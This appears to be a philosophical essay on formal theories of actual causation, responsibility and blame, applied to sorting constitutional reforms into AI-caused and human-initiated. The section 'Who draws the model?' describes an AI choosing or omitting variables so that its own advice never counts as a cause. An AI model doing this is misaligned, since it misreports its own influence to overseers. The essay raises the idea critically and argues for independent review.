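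If the commission publishes first and the AI withholds its own draft, the same calculation shows that the commission's publication is a cause and the AI's draft is not. The definitions therefore distinguish three situations that the but-for test treats alike because the change would have happened without the AI in all of them.

### Which verdict protects human choice?

Someone who wants to protect human choice might accept the but-for verdict on case (b). People reached the same plan by themselves, and the council got the constitution it would have had anyway. If what matters is which outcomes people can reach, the AI didn't remove any of them.

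This defence assumes that we know what the commission would have done. In the model, the draft was certain to appear and succeed, but a real draft can leak, split the commission or lose support in debate. An AI's claim that people would have made the change anyway is therefore a forecast, and by acting first the AI has removed the chance to check it.

Speed makes this problem worse. An AI that drafts in an hour what takes a commission a year will nearly always publish first. It could carry out every reform that people were going to make, and under the but-for test it would not count as a cause of any of them. After enough of this, people might stop setting up commissions. They would then have lost both the backup that kept the AI from counting as a cause in the early cases and their practice in governing themselves.

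These are good reasons to flag case (b) as AI-caused. In case (a), the AI didn't silence anyone. The commission finished its work and published a plan that was enough for adoption, so the change can reasonably be called human-initiated. The modified definition supports treating the cases differently, since the AI's publication is a cause in (b) but only part of one in (a). But it treats the AI and the commission alike in (a), and in a richer model of (b) with a real vote, the council's approval would still be a but-for cause.

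But freezing variables can give counterintuitive results, as in another story about the bodyguard. This time the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has added the antidote and the assassin wants to make him look good. If we freeze the poison and remove the antidote, the employer dies, so all three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival. Intuitively it isn't one, since it only cancelled a danger it had created. An AI could likewise count as a cause of a constitution's survival if its safeguards provoked the attack they then defeated.

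Halpern proposes to exclude this verdict with the normality filter, because an assassin who adds poison when there is no antidote contradicts the story. But case (b) depends on a similar contradiction, a commission that shelves its draft when no AI has published anything. Rosenberg and Glymour, in their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, make this objection to the rock-throwing example. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we need a world in which Billy throws accurately, nothing gets in the way and he still misses. They argue that this world is abnormal by any reasonable standard, so with the filter added, Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause. Halpern answers that such a miss "does not seem so abnormal", which they find ad hoc. Anyone sorting societal changes would face the same choice, because a strict filter keeps the safeguards from being falsely credited but probably also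 keeps the AI in case (b) from counting as a cause.

### The same idea from several sources

Both patterns occur in the history of science, because people often reach the same idea independently. In July 1858 the Linnean Society of London heard papers on natural selection by Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace at a single meeting, which resembles case (a). The discovery of Neptune in 1846 is closer to the two rocks. Johann Galle found the planet from Berlin, using Urbain Le Verrier's prediction of its position. James Challis was already searching from Cambridge and had recorded the planet twice without recognising it. He would probably have found it before long, yet we still say that Le Verrier's prediction led to the discovery. The modified definition gives the same result if we freeze the fact that Challis had not recognised the planet. A historian who asks whether astronomy would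 have taken a different course without Le Verrier is asking a but-for question, and may well answer no.

Similar advice from several AI systems has the structure of case (a). Suppose that three companies' systems each recommend selection by lot, and that any one recommendation would have been enough to bring about the change. None of them is a but-for cause. Under the original and updated definitions, each recommendation is a cause. Under the modified definition, the three together are a cause, and each is part of that cause. If the systems agree because the companies trained them on the same data, we can add a variable for the choice of that data. That choice may then be a but-for cause of the change.

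The modified definition, however, handles cases where one party follows another badly. Rosenberg and Glymour imagine a gang leader who orders his followers to join him in a murder. Everyone shoots at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. Let X = 1 if the leader shoots, Y = 1 if a follower shoots and Z = 1 if the victim dies. The follower always obeys, so Y = X, and Z = 1 if X = 1 or Y = 1. If we set X = 0, nobody shoots and the victim lives, so the leader's act is a but-for cause. If we set Y = 0, the leader still kills the victim. The two acts together don't count as a cause either, because a cause must be minimal and the leader's act is already a cause by itself. The follower's shot is therefore neither a cause nor part of one, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result". Supposing that followers only probably obey doesn't help, because under Halpern's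 treatment of probability, the follower's shot still has zero probability of being a cause.

In politics this rule can exclude either the human or the AI as a cause. If the commission republishes whatever the AI publishes, the AI's plan is the only cause, which seems right, since the commission added no judgment. But suppose a president forges enough ballots to win a referendum and orders an AI to forge the same number again. The AI is now the follower, so its forgeries do not count as a cause of the result. The original and updated definitions do count them, because they allow the contingency in which the president forges nothing and the AI forges ballots anyway.

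Unequal contributions cause a different difficulty. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, either amount is enough, and under the modified definition the two companies together are a cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause, since A's pollution would have killed the fish by itself and B's would not. The same problem arises if an AI's campaign wins 100,000 votes for a reform, a citizens' campaign wins 60,000, and the reform needs 80,000. The citizens' campaign is not a cause, though it would have been one if the AI had persuaded only half as many people. Under the earlier definitions it can still count as a cause, but only if the model includes the possibility that the AI's campaign was smaller.

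### Who draws the model?

Halpern returns to the forest fire to show how much depends on the choice of variables, and his method applies directly to case (a). We add a variable B for the commission's plan being the only one published, so that B = 1 if H = 1 and A = 0. We then rewrite the rule for adoption as P = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1, which doesn't change when the council adopts the plan. Both plans are actually published, so B = 0, and we may now freeze B at that value. If we then set A = 0, the council adopts nothing, so the AI's publication is a cause. If we set H = 0 instead, the AI's plan still passes. The commission's publication is no longer even part of a cause, and this time all three versions of the definition agree. A modeller who adds the mirror-image variable B′ instead of B will find that the commission's publication is a cause and the AI's is not.

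| Variables added to case (a) | Rule for adoption | Verdict of the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | A or H | The pair is the cause |
| Three variables: only the AI's plan, only the commission's, both | Any of the three | Each publication is a cause |
| B: only the commission's plan | A or B | Only the AI's publication is a cause |
| B′: only the AI's plan | H or B′ | Only the commission's publication is a cause |

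Halpern considers this a strength. He argues that if a model has a variable for a mechanism, the modeller cares about that mechanism, and the verdict should reflect it. It looks more like a defect when sorting changes into human-initiated and AI-caused, because a useful test must not depend on arbitrary modelling choices, and here adding one variable moves the reform from one class to the other.

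We could try to limit this problem by allowing only variables for events that someone could change separately. This rules out B if it is just shorthand for "the commission published and the AI did not", because holding B at 0 while the commission publishes and the AI doesn't would be a contradiction. B can stay if it is a real step, for example if a clerk puts the commission's plan on the agenda only when there is no AI plan. In that case the AI's plan displaced the commission's, much as in case (b), and the AI should count as the cause.

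This rule would not settle every dispute, because the verdict can depend on which variables the model uses. Suppose a railway engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If the model has separate variables for the train's being on the left track and on the right, we can hold fixed the fact that it wasn't on the left, and flipping the switch becomes a cause. Case (b) allows the same choice between two models, both of which describe real events. With a single variable for whose plan reached the council, the AI changed how the reform came about but did not cause it. With separate variables for the two publications, the AI caused the reform.

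Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, welcomes this kind of disagreement because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the world. His example is another car crash, which a politician may blame on the legal drinking age and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up. Each may learn something useful from a different model. Both want to prevent the next crash, but a company whose AI has helped change a constitution has an interest in which model people use.

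The simplest way to get a favourable verdict is to leave a variable out. Only endogenous variables can be causes, so in a model of lung cancer with no variable for smoking, smoking can't be a cause. An AI could treat its own advice as part of the background and find that the advice never causes anything. Treating people's convictions as background when the AI has helped shape them is a less obvious version of the same mistake. Structural causal models assume that endogenous variables never affect exogenous ones, and *Counterfactual Spaces* points out that this is often unreasonable, as with supply and demand. In the council of eleven, the exogenous variables included the settled convictions of four members. If those members had spent years discussing politics with the AI, its influence on them would appear in the model as their own opinion.

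An AI that applies the test to its own conduct should therefore not choose the variables. A court or an independent body could choose them, ideally before anyone knows what verdict they will produce and after opponents of the change have had a chance to propose their own. This wouldn't make the choice objective, but it would stop the AI, which has an interest in the verdict, from making it alone.

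### Rival definitions

In 1985, before the Halpern–Pearl definitions existed, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test to handle overdetermination, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that condition. In case (a), the AI's publication is enough by itself, and so is the commission's, so both are causes. In case (b), only the AI's publication is a cause. The gang's followers also count as causes, because each of their shots was enough to kill.

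Halpern's main objection is that Wright never says exactly what "sufficient" means. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright replies that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern answers that the first two facts guarantee her death whether or not David shoots her. He also asks whether, if we start adding conditions, we must add that she had no natural immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

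Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, uses the structural equations to supply the missing definition of sufficiency. A set of facts is sufficient for an event if, given those facts, the event's own equation produces it whatever values the other endogenous variables take. A fact is a direct NESS cause of an event if adding it to an insufficient set of actual facts makes the set sufficient. A fact is also a cause if a chain of direct NESS causes links it to the event.

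The chains bring back an old problem, in which the AI causes the change by leaving people alone. If the AI stays silent and the commission publishes, the AI's silence directly causes the commission's publishing, which directly causes adoption. Beckers avoids this by comparing the paths along which an event and its alternatives act. An event is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have produced the same outcome along the same path or part of it. When the AI publishes in case (b), it acts directly on the council. Its silence would have acted only through the commission, which is a new path, so publishing is a cause. When the AI stays silent, it acts through the commission, and publishing would have produced adoption along a shorter path with no new steps. Silence is therefore not a cause, and someone who wants to protect human choice would want both verdicts.

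Beckers has since approached the question differently. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, he complains that theorists have argued at length about how to ignore a backup but have hardly discussed why we should. His answer is that we are rarely certain of a causal model, so we should also consider simpler models that leave more possibilities open. To simplify a model, we remove an arrow and let chance replace the missing influence. In the rock-throwing case, we can remove the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Because it might have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, her throw is a cause. In case (b), we can likewise remove the arrow from the commission to the council, which makes the AI's publication a cause. This reasoning suits the sorting problem because we are unsure whether the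 commission would have succeeded.

Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions in seven papers. To apply the latest, one starts from a description that leaves open whether the cause and the effect happened, adds the cause, and checks whether the effect follows. They present this as an alternative to counterfactual theories, since it doesn't consider what would have happened without the cause. It handles simple overdetermination well. If two soldiers shoot a victim at once, each shot is a cause. But it also requires that the facts left out of the description be deviant, meaning that they depart from a default or a norm.

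Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, proves that this seventh definition is equivalent both to their fifth, which they had presented as a different kind of theory, and to a definition that does depend on what would have happened without the cause. The condition about deviance also faces a more practical objection. In a standard example, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The supervisor's intention is deviant, because it is murderous, so we may leave it out, and the trainee's shot counts as a cause of death. Now suppose that a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervising surgeon stands ready to take over. The structure is the same, but this supervisor's intention is proper, so we can't leave it out, and the trainee's operation doesn't count as a cause of the patient's survival.

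A constitutional commission is like the supervising surgeon because it is supposed to have a draft ready. So under Andreas and Günther's definition, the AI that publishes first in case (b) doesn't cause the change, though it would if the backup were a group of conspirators. This is the opposite of what someone protecting human choice needs, because the AI wouldn't count as a cause when it displaced people who were doing their job.

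### One definition or several?

Beckers also questions how theorists test definitions. Andreas and Günther changed their minds about why a preempting assassin is a cause and a railway switch is not, and Beckers concludes that such intuitions can't serve as fixed data. Theorists disagree about many of the standard cases. Rosenberg and Glymour work through Halpern's definition and the variants of normality he adds to it, and conclude that "no coherent, adequate theory of actual causation emerges".

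One explanation for these failures is that causation isn't a single relation. The philosopher Ned Hall has argued that we use the word "cause" for both dependence and production. An outcome depends on an event if it would not have happened otherwise, and an event produces an outcome if a process runs from one to the other. The two usually occur together, but in case (b) the AI produced the change even though the change didn't depend on it. Conversely, when an AI could have blocked a reform but let it pass, people produced the reform, though it depended on the AI's restraint.

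If Hall is right, it is a mistake to look for a single verdict on such cases. A developer should ask about dependence when the worry is that an AI has closed off options, and about production when the worry is that an AI is doing people's governing for them. The sorting problem involves both worries, so a record of each major change could include both answers. The record wouldn't tell us how to classify a change when the answers differ, but it would stop an AI from using the answer to one question as an excuse under the other. Beckers's approach of first asking what a causal claim is for also supports fitting the question to the worry, although Beckers uses it to support a single definition.

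### The cost of finding causes

Even with an agreed definition and model, finding the causes can take a lot of computing. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a suggested contingency is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. With 30 other variables, there are more than a billion combinations we might freeze. The earlier versions of the definition are harder still, because every contingency must also pass part (b), which requires another search.

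*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) reports that existing programs for finding exact causes work only when every variable is true or false and all the equations are known, and that they typically find only the shortest cause. The paper's own algorithms are approximate and handle more kinds of model. They keep only a limited number of promising combinations at each step. The user has to supply a way to determine whether a given intervention would have prevented the outcome, such as the equations, a simulator or a physical system to experiment on. Engineers can often provide one for a brake or a power grid, but no one can rerun a country's constitutional debate without the AI.

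Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) write in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* that exact theories of actual causation work only for "toy-sized models". They sample many contingencies and average the results, rather than searching for one that reveals a dependence, so their method gives a score instead of a yes or no. On a small model that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores matched the exact verdicts on all ten checks. The method also worked on models too large for an exact search. But sampling can miss a rare contingency, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as an exhaustive search. In case (b) the verdict depends on freezing one variable, the commission's silence. If a search through a model of an entire society misses that variable, the AI's publication will appear to have made no difference.

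## Degrees of responsibility and blame

For the council of eleven, the Halpern–Pearl definitions find too many causes. The AI's recommendation caused the change to selection by lot, and every member's vote is a cause or part of one. A score might still separate a change that an AI drove from one to which it only added its voice. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose such a score, which they call the degree of responsibility. An event that isn't a cause scores 0. A cause scores

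1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we must change to make the outcome depend on that event.

A but-for cause needs no changes, so it scores 1. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1. In a 1001–0 victory, each voter scores 1/501.

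The score measures how close an event came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both score 1, although the voter in the larger election could fairly say that many others voted the same way. Halpern cites some evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly this way, and later evidence that they also consider how many different changes would make an event decisive.

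### Scoring the council

If the AI stays silent, the plan fails 4–7 with no other changes, so the AI's recommendation has k = 0 and scores 1 under every version of the definition. The members' scores depend on the version.

Chockler and Halpern used the original definition of 2001. To score member 1, who favoured the plan from the start, we can choose this contingency:

- The AI stays silent, so A = 0.
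- Members 5 and 6 vote yes anyway, as they actually did.
- Members 7 to 11 follow the AI and vote no.

The plan now passes 6–5, and it fails if member 1 switches. We changed only one variable, A. Holding members 5 and 6 to their actual votes does not add to k, and neither do the other five votes, which changed as a result of the equations. So k = 1 and member 1 scores 1/2. For member 5, we silence the AI and hold only member 6's vote at yes. The same six people vote yes, so member 5 also scores 1/2. One of these two calculations gives the same score for each of the other council members.

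The updated definition of 2005 rules out this contingency because it requires the plan to pass even if we impose only part of the contingency. Suppose we silence the AI but don't hold members 5 and 6 to their actual votes. Because they follow the AI, they then vote no, and the plan fails 4–7 even though member 1 still votes yes. Any contingency that silences the AI fails in the same way, so we have to change votes directly. Bringing an 11–0 vote down to 6–5 takes five changes, which gives k = 5 and a score of 1/6 for each member. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) uses the updated definition and gives the same score for an ordinary 11–0 election. Under the modified definition of 2015, each vote is part of a cause made up of six votes, and the usual extension of the score again gives 1/6.

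The updated score is easier to defend than the score of 1/2, which relies on a hypothetical case where the AI says nothing but two of its followers vote as though it had spoken. The score of 1/2 also counts the loss of five votes as a single change, which makes each member seem closer to deciding the outcome than any of them was.

The scores of 1 for the AI and 1/6 for each member add up to 17/6, so they can't be read as shares of the change. Halpern warns that degrees of responsibility don't behave like probabilities. A score of 1 for the AI also doesn't lower anyone else's score. If exactly six members had voted yes, and all six only because of the AI, each of them would have scored 1 as well.

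The score is also a poor measure of how much an AI did. If five or fewer members favour the plan from the start and the AI persuades all the others, its recommendation scores 1, so an AI that won over all eleven members gets the same score as one that won over six. When six members already favour the plan, the score drops to 1/2, because one of them would have to switch sides for the AI's recommendation to be decisive. With eight in favour it is 1/4, and with ten it is 1/6.

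### Splitting and merging agents

The scores change if we redraw the boundaries between agents, even if nobody acts differently. The table uses the updated definition.

| How the model represents the agents | Score of the AI | Score of the members |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, eleven separate votes | 1 | 1/6 each |
| One AI, one variable for the council's decision | 1 | 1 for the council |
| Two AI instances, one advising four of the seven persuadable members and the other advising three | 1/2 each | 1/3 or 1/4 each |
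| Seven AI instances, each advising one persuadable member | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |

Treating the council as one body raises its score from 1/6 to 1, because the plan fails if the council rejects it. Running the AI as seven instances lowers each instance's score to that of a single voter. With two instances, even the council members' scores rise, because removing one instance eliminates several votes at once without defeating the plan.

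Halpern describes a similar problem in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. If the blocks can't be split, only the voter with eight votes is a cause of the win. If they can, the voter with three scores 1/2, because one change, such as splitting the larger block 4–4, makes the smaller block decisive. A voter with one vote would still score 1/2 against a block of a thousand. Similarly, the four members who favoured selection by lot from the start score 1/6 each as individuals, but as a block they score 0 if the other seven must vote together and 1/2 if the seven can divide.

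Halpern considers several repairs. The score could fall faster, as 1/2ᵏ, or it could reflect the share of possible changes that make an event decisive. Under the second repair, the smaller voter would score 3/8, because three of the eight ways to change the larger block make the smaller voter decisive.

A third repair gives each variable a weight. An event of weight w then scores w/(w + v), where v is the smallest total weight of the other variables that we must change. In the earlier example, the AI's campaign wins 100,000 votes and the citizens' campaign wins 60,000. If the reform needs only 50,000, each campaign scores 1/2 without weights. Weighted by votes, the AI's campaign scores 5/8 and the citizens' 3/8, which looks fairer. But if the reform needs 150,000 votes, both campaigns are but-for causes and score 1, whatever their weights. Chockler and Halpern overlook this in their example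 of a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a score of 1/2 and suggest weights to separate them, but the porch would have stood if either load had been missing, so both people should score 1 with or without weights.

None of these repairs determines what counts as one agent. A reasonable rule is to treat everything a single decision controls as one agent. If one company chose the model and the instructions for all seven instances, a variable for that choice scores 1, because a different choice would have stopped all seven. The same rule would merge council members who vote as their party tells them, but not members who happen to agree.

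### Backups and low scores

In case (b), the AI published a plan first and a human commission shelved its own draft. If we hold the commission's silence fixed, adoption depends on the AI's publication and we haven't changed any actual value, so the AI scores 1. But Chockler and Halpern allow the modeller to rule out unreasonable settings, such as one in which a perfectly accurate thrower misses. If we rule out the setting in which the commission has a draft, sees no AI plan and still doesn't publish, we have to remove the draft to make adoption depend on the AI. That one change lowers the AI's score to 1/2. If nine commissions held drafts in reserve, the same act by the AI would score 1/10.

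The degree of responsibility also depends on how k is counted. Chockler and Halpern count only the variables whose values change. Chockler's later definition counts every variable in the contingency, including those held at their actual values. Under that definition, holding the commission's silence fixed makes k equal to 1, so the AI's degree of responsibility is 1/2 without any restriction on the settings.

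A responsibility score that falls when there are backups is useful in model checking, which tests whether a design meets its specification. There, a low score for every component shows that the system can survive the failure of any one of them. A low score for an AI might likewise be a good sign about a society where many groups can draft a constitution, but it doesn't show that the AI held back. American tort law generally doesn't dilute responsibility in this way. Chockler and Halpern report the principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another also caused the injury, and the injured person can sometimes recover the full loss from either.

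### Blame depends on what the agent knew

We can calculate an act's degree of responsibility only if we know all the facts. To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should expect its act to have. We list the situations the agent considers possible before acting, multiply the act's degree of responsibility in each by that situation's probability, and add the results.

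A firing squad shows the difference between responsibility and blame. Ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1, and the other nine have 0. If each thinks he is equally likely to have the live bullets, all ten have degree of blame 1/10. Ten AI systems might similarly send memos of advice to a council that will read only one of them. The system whose memo is read may turn out to have caused a reform, but all ten took the same risk of causing one.

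We can also calculate blame for the AI that advised the council of eleven. Suppose that before speaking, it thought there was a 50% chance that four members already favoured selection by lot and a 50% chance that eight did, and it expected to persuade the rest in either case. Its recommendation would have a degree of responsibility of 1 in the first situation and 1/4 in the second, so its degree of blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 5/8. "Blame" here doesn't imply that the reform was bad.

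An agent's degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use to assess it. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, his degree of blame is 0 relative to what he believed. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what he would then have known, his degree of blame is high. They add that legal theories have also used a third standard, what the agent believes after seeing the result.

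### Dividing blame among a group

If each person expects to make no difference, everyone can escape blame for something they did together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen who share a lake. The fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes his own restraint would be useless, and overfishes too. If we measure each fisherman's blame by how much he individually changed the probability of the outcome, each gets nearly zero, though as a group they destroyed the fishery.

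Their solution first calculates the group's blame. It takes the difference between the probability of the outcome as things stood and its probability if the group had coordinated to avoid it, then multiplies this difference by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of coordinating and a larger N gives that cost less weight. Fishermen would therefore have little blame if they had no common language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines.

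They then divide the blame using the Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games. It is the only method that meets three conditions:

- The individual shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Renaming the agents doesn't change their shares.
- An agent that adds more to the blame of every possible subgroup in one scenario than in another doesn't get a smaller share in the first.

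To calculate an agent's share of the blame, we imagine the agents joining a group one at a time, record how much the group's blame increases when that agent joins, and average the increases over every possible order.

The calculation for the council assumes that coordination is free and that everyone knows how the others will respond. The AI can stop the plan alone by staying silent, while stopping it without the AI takes six members. If the AI and the eleven members line up in random order, the AI adds the power to stop the plan when at most five members are ahead of it, which means it is in one of the first six places. Its share is therefore 6/12, or 1/2. The eleven members split the other half equally and get 1/22 each.

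These numbers add up to 1, and they are less sensitive to how we divide the actors into agents. If we merge the council into one agent, it gets 1/2 and the AI keeps its 1/2. Splitting the AI into seven instances still lowers its total, but only to about 0.35. However, members 1 to 4 get the same share as the seven whom the AI persuaded, because the Shapley value divides the power to prevent the plan regardless of who wanted it.

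The power to prevent an outcome also includes the power to pressure others. In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven and fails because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that any group of members could raise everyone's chances by applying social pressure. She gets 0.073 of a total group blame of 0.390. If changing her own vote had carried a lower cost, her share would have been 0.120. Even a member with the same beliefs who voted for the bill gets 0.022, because she could have helped pressure the others. By this reasoning, an AI that advised against a reform and then respected the vote would share the blame for the reform, because it could have pressured voters to reject it. To avoid that result, we would have to assign a very high cost to an AI pressuring voters, and we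 would be basing that cost on a view about how AIs should behave.

The first condition is also open to challenge. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient has its own share of the flavour. If an AI and a council develop a plan together over many drafts, there may be no correct way to divide responsibility for it between them.

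### Decisions made in sequence

An AI that advises a government will usually do so many times, and its later advice may depend on how people responded to its earlier advice. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study this kind of case in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. These processes are a standard model of several agents who act over a series of steps, each seeing only part of the situation.

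An agent can lower its own degree of responsibility by planning a second attempt in case it doesn't make the first. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity, but would have done it at the second if he hadn't. The death depends on the first poisoning only if we also rule out the second, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. It would be 1 if he had planned no second attempt. Similarly, an AI that recommends a plan in March, and would have recommended it again in April if the council had ignored it, is half as responsible by this measure as an AI that would have given up.

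They propose leaving an agent's own acts out when counting the changes in the contingency, which gives both assassins a score of 1. They also score agents instead of single acts. If the smallest cause that includes an agent's acts consists of six acts, all the agent's own, the agent scores 6/6. This solves the problem of the seven instances if we count them as one agent, because silencing any six of them defeats the plan, but we still have to decide whether to count them that way.

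Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the definition of a cause. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts the antidote as a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had still gone there. Adding normality doesn't solve this, since it can leave the death with no cause. They propose two conditions. First, an act can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined world; otherwise it belongs to the contingency. Second, the cause and its contingency together must contain nothing unnecessary. The second condition excludes the antidote, because the death depends on where the antidote went only if we hold the poison in the wine, and changing the assassin's choice would have saved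 the victim by itself. Under their definition, only the poisoning is a cause. Similarly, if an AI strengthened a country's courts and attackers noticed and targeted its newspapers instead, that alone would not make the AI's act a cause of the attack.

They tested these ideas on a card game between two teams of two. One five-round game that ended in a draw had 19 different combinations of causes and contingencies. As their scoring methods used more of this information, the ranking of two players reversed. In a larger set of games, they corrected the players' scores for breaches of the two conditions, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method. If the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two card players, a government would need to choose its method before looking at the case.

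In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) developed a faster search for the causes because exact responsibility scores take too long to compute in large models. They also found that even an unlimited search may not come close to the right scores when the record of events contains too little information about the hidden circumstances. For example, a council's minutes may not show which members had already made up their minds.

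*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, holding an agent responsible only if it had a strategy that guaranteed preventing the outcome, however the others acted. The AI had no such strategy, because the council could have adopted selection by lot without its advice. No single member had one either, since the other ten could have outvoted that member, but six members together did. This test preserves the idea that the decision belonged to the council, but it would also excuse an AI whose advice people nearly always follow, as long as they remain able to refuse.

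### Foresight

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) combines a causal condition with an epistemic one about what the agent believed. It builds on the work of Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who use a version of the NESS test. As Beckers reads them, an agent is responsible if its act passes that test and it believed that another act would have been less likely to cause the outcome. This suggests that causation comes in degrees, measured by how much the agent's choice raised the probability of its causing the outcome.

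Their version of the test covers only direct causes. In the council's equations, adoption depends directly on the votes, so all eleven votes pass the test, but the AI's recommendation doesn't because it affects adoption only through the votes. We could include the AI by treating "vote as the AI recommends" as a member's strategy and letting strategies be causes. Beckers objects that causes are events or omissions, and a conditional strategy is neither. He uses his own counterfactual NESS definition, which follows chains of causes and counts both the recommendation and the votes as causes.

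He also changes the condition about belief. An agent that caused an outcome is responsible for it if, by its own estimate, it had an alternative that either

- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

The second clause covers a firing squad whose members all have live bullets and know that the others will shoot. None of them can save the prisoner, but each could decline to kill him. The clause also covers an AI that publishes a plan while certain that a commission would otherwise publish the same one, since the AI could have left the task to the commission.

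The degree of responsibility in this account is E + αC, where E is how much the act raised the probability of the outcome, C is how much it raised the probability of causing it, and α is the weight given to C. Both E and C compare the act with the best alternative. Suppose the AI expects selection by lot to pass with probability 0.95 if it recommends the plan and 0.05 if it stays silent. A member who expects a landslide thinks that voting yes raises the probability only from 0.98 to 0.99. With α = 0.1, the AI scores 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995, and the member scores 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.109. Most of the difference comes from what each expected.

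Expectations can reduce people's responsibility in another way. Beckers describes two assassins who both shoot, though only one is known to be reliable. The reliable one is more responsible, because he expected the victim to live if he didn't shoot, while the other expected the victim to die anyway. If an AI always had a workable constitution ready to publish, a human commission could reasonably expect its work to make little difference. Its degree of responsibility for a reform would then fall, even if it did all the work.

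The gap widens when the AI foresees consequences that the people it advises do not. Suppose it predicts that officials chosen by lot, being new to their jobs, will come to rely on it for most decisions within ten years, and the council doesn't foresee this. When it happens, the council members have helped cause it, but they aren't responsible for it because they had no reason to think that voting no would make it less likely. The AI is responsible because it foresaw the result. The adoption of selection by lot could then count as partly the council's doing, and the dependence that followed as the AI's.

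This is a sensible result, but it relies on what the AI actually believed, so an AI that never looked ten years ahead would escape responsibility. We can close that gap as the lawyer did with the doctor, by asking what the AI ought to have known. That standard is hard to set because a doctor's duty to know comes from medical literature and the practice of other doctors, and no comparable body of practice exists for an AI that advises on constitutions. Holding the AI only to what the people it advises could have foreseen would waste its main advantage over them. It seems better to expect it to know whatever it could have worked out with effort that matched the stakes.

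By that standard, however, a very capable forecaster would be responsible for almost everything it caused. The epistemic condition excuses people from responsibility for most remote consequences of their actions because they can't foresee them. A clerk who corrects the date on a meeting notice, for example, can't know that the larger attendance will lead to a new constitution. The condition might not excuse an AI that made the same correction and could have predicted the result.

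If the AI tells the council what it foresees, and the members believe the forecast but still vote for selection by lot, they meet the epistemic condition for the dependence that follows and share responsibility for it. The AI's score need not fall, because it still made the recommendation and knew its likely result.

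## Options and advice supplied by an AI

An AI that advises a council affects society only through the members, who read what it writes and make a choice that changes how everyone lives. In the council of eleven, a single variable represented the AI's whole contribution, either a recommendation or silence. But an adviser can also decide which plans the members hear about and, over time, influence what they want from a plan.

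### Four kinds of supply

Four acts need separating: inventing an option that nobody had thought of, shortlisting some options and leaving out the rest, recommending one, and changing what people want. Suppose a council has to choose one reform from several. Let

- O be the reforms that anyone has thought of,
- S be the reforms on the council's agenda, taken from O,
- B be what the members believe about each reform,
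- W be what the members want for their society, and
- C be the reform they adopt, which is the one on the agenda that would best serve W if B were true.

An AI that invents a reform adds it to O, and an AI that shortlists reforms determines S. A recommendation works mainly through B, while persuasion can also change W. Each of these acts can change C, so each can be a but-for cause of a reform.

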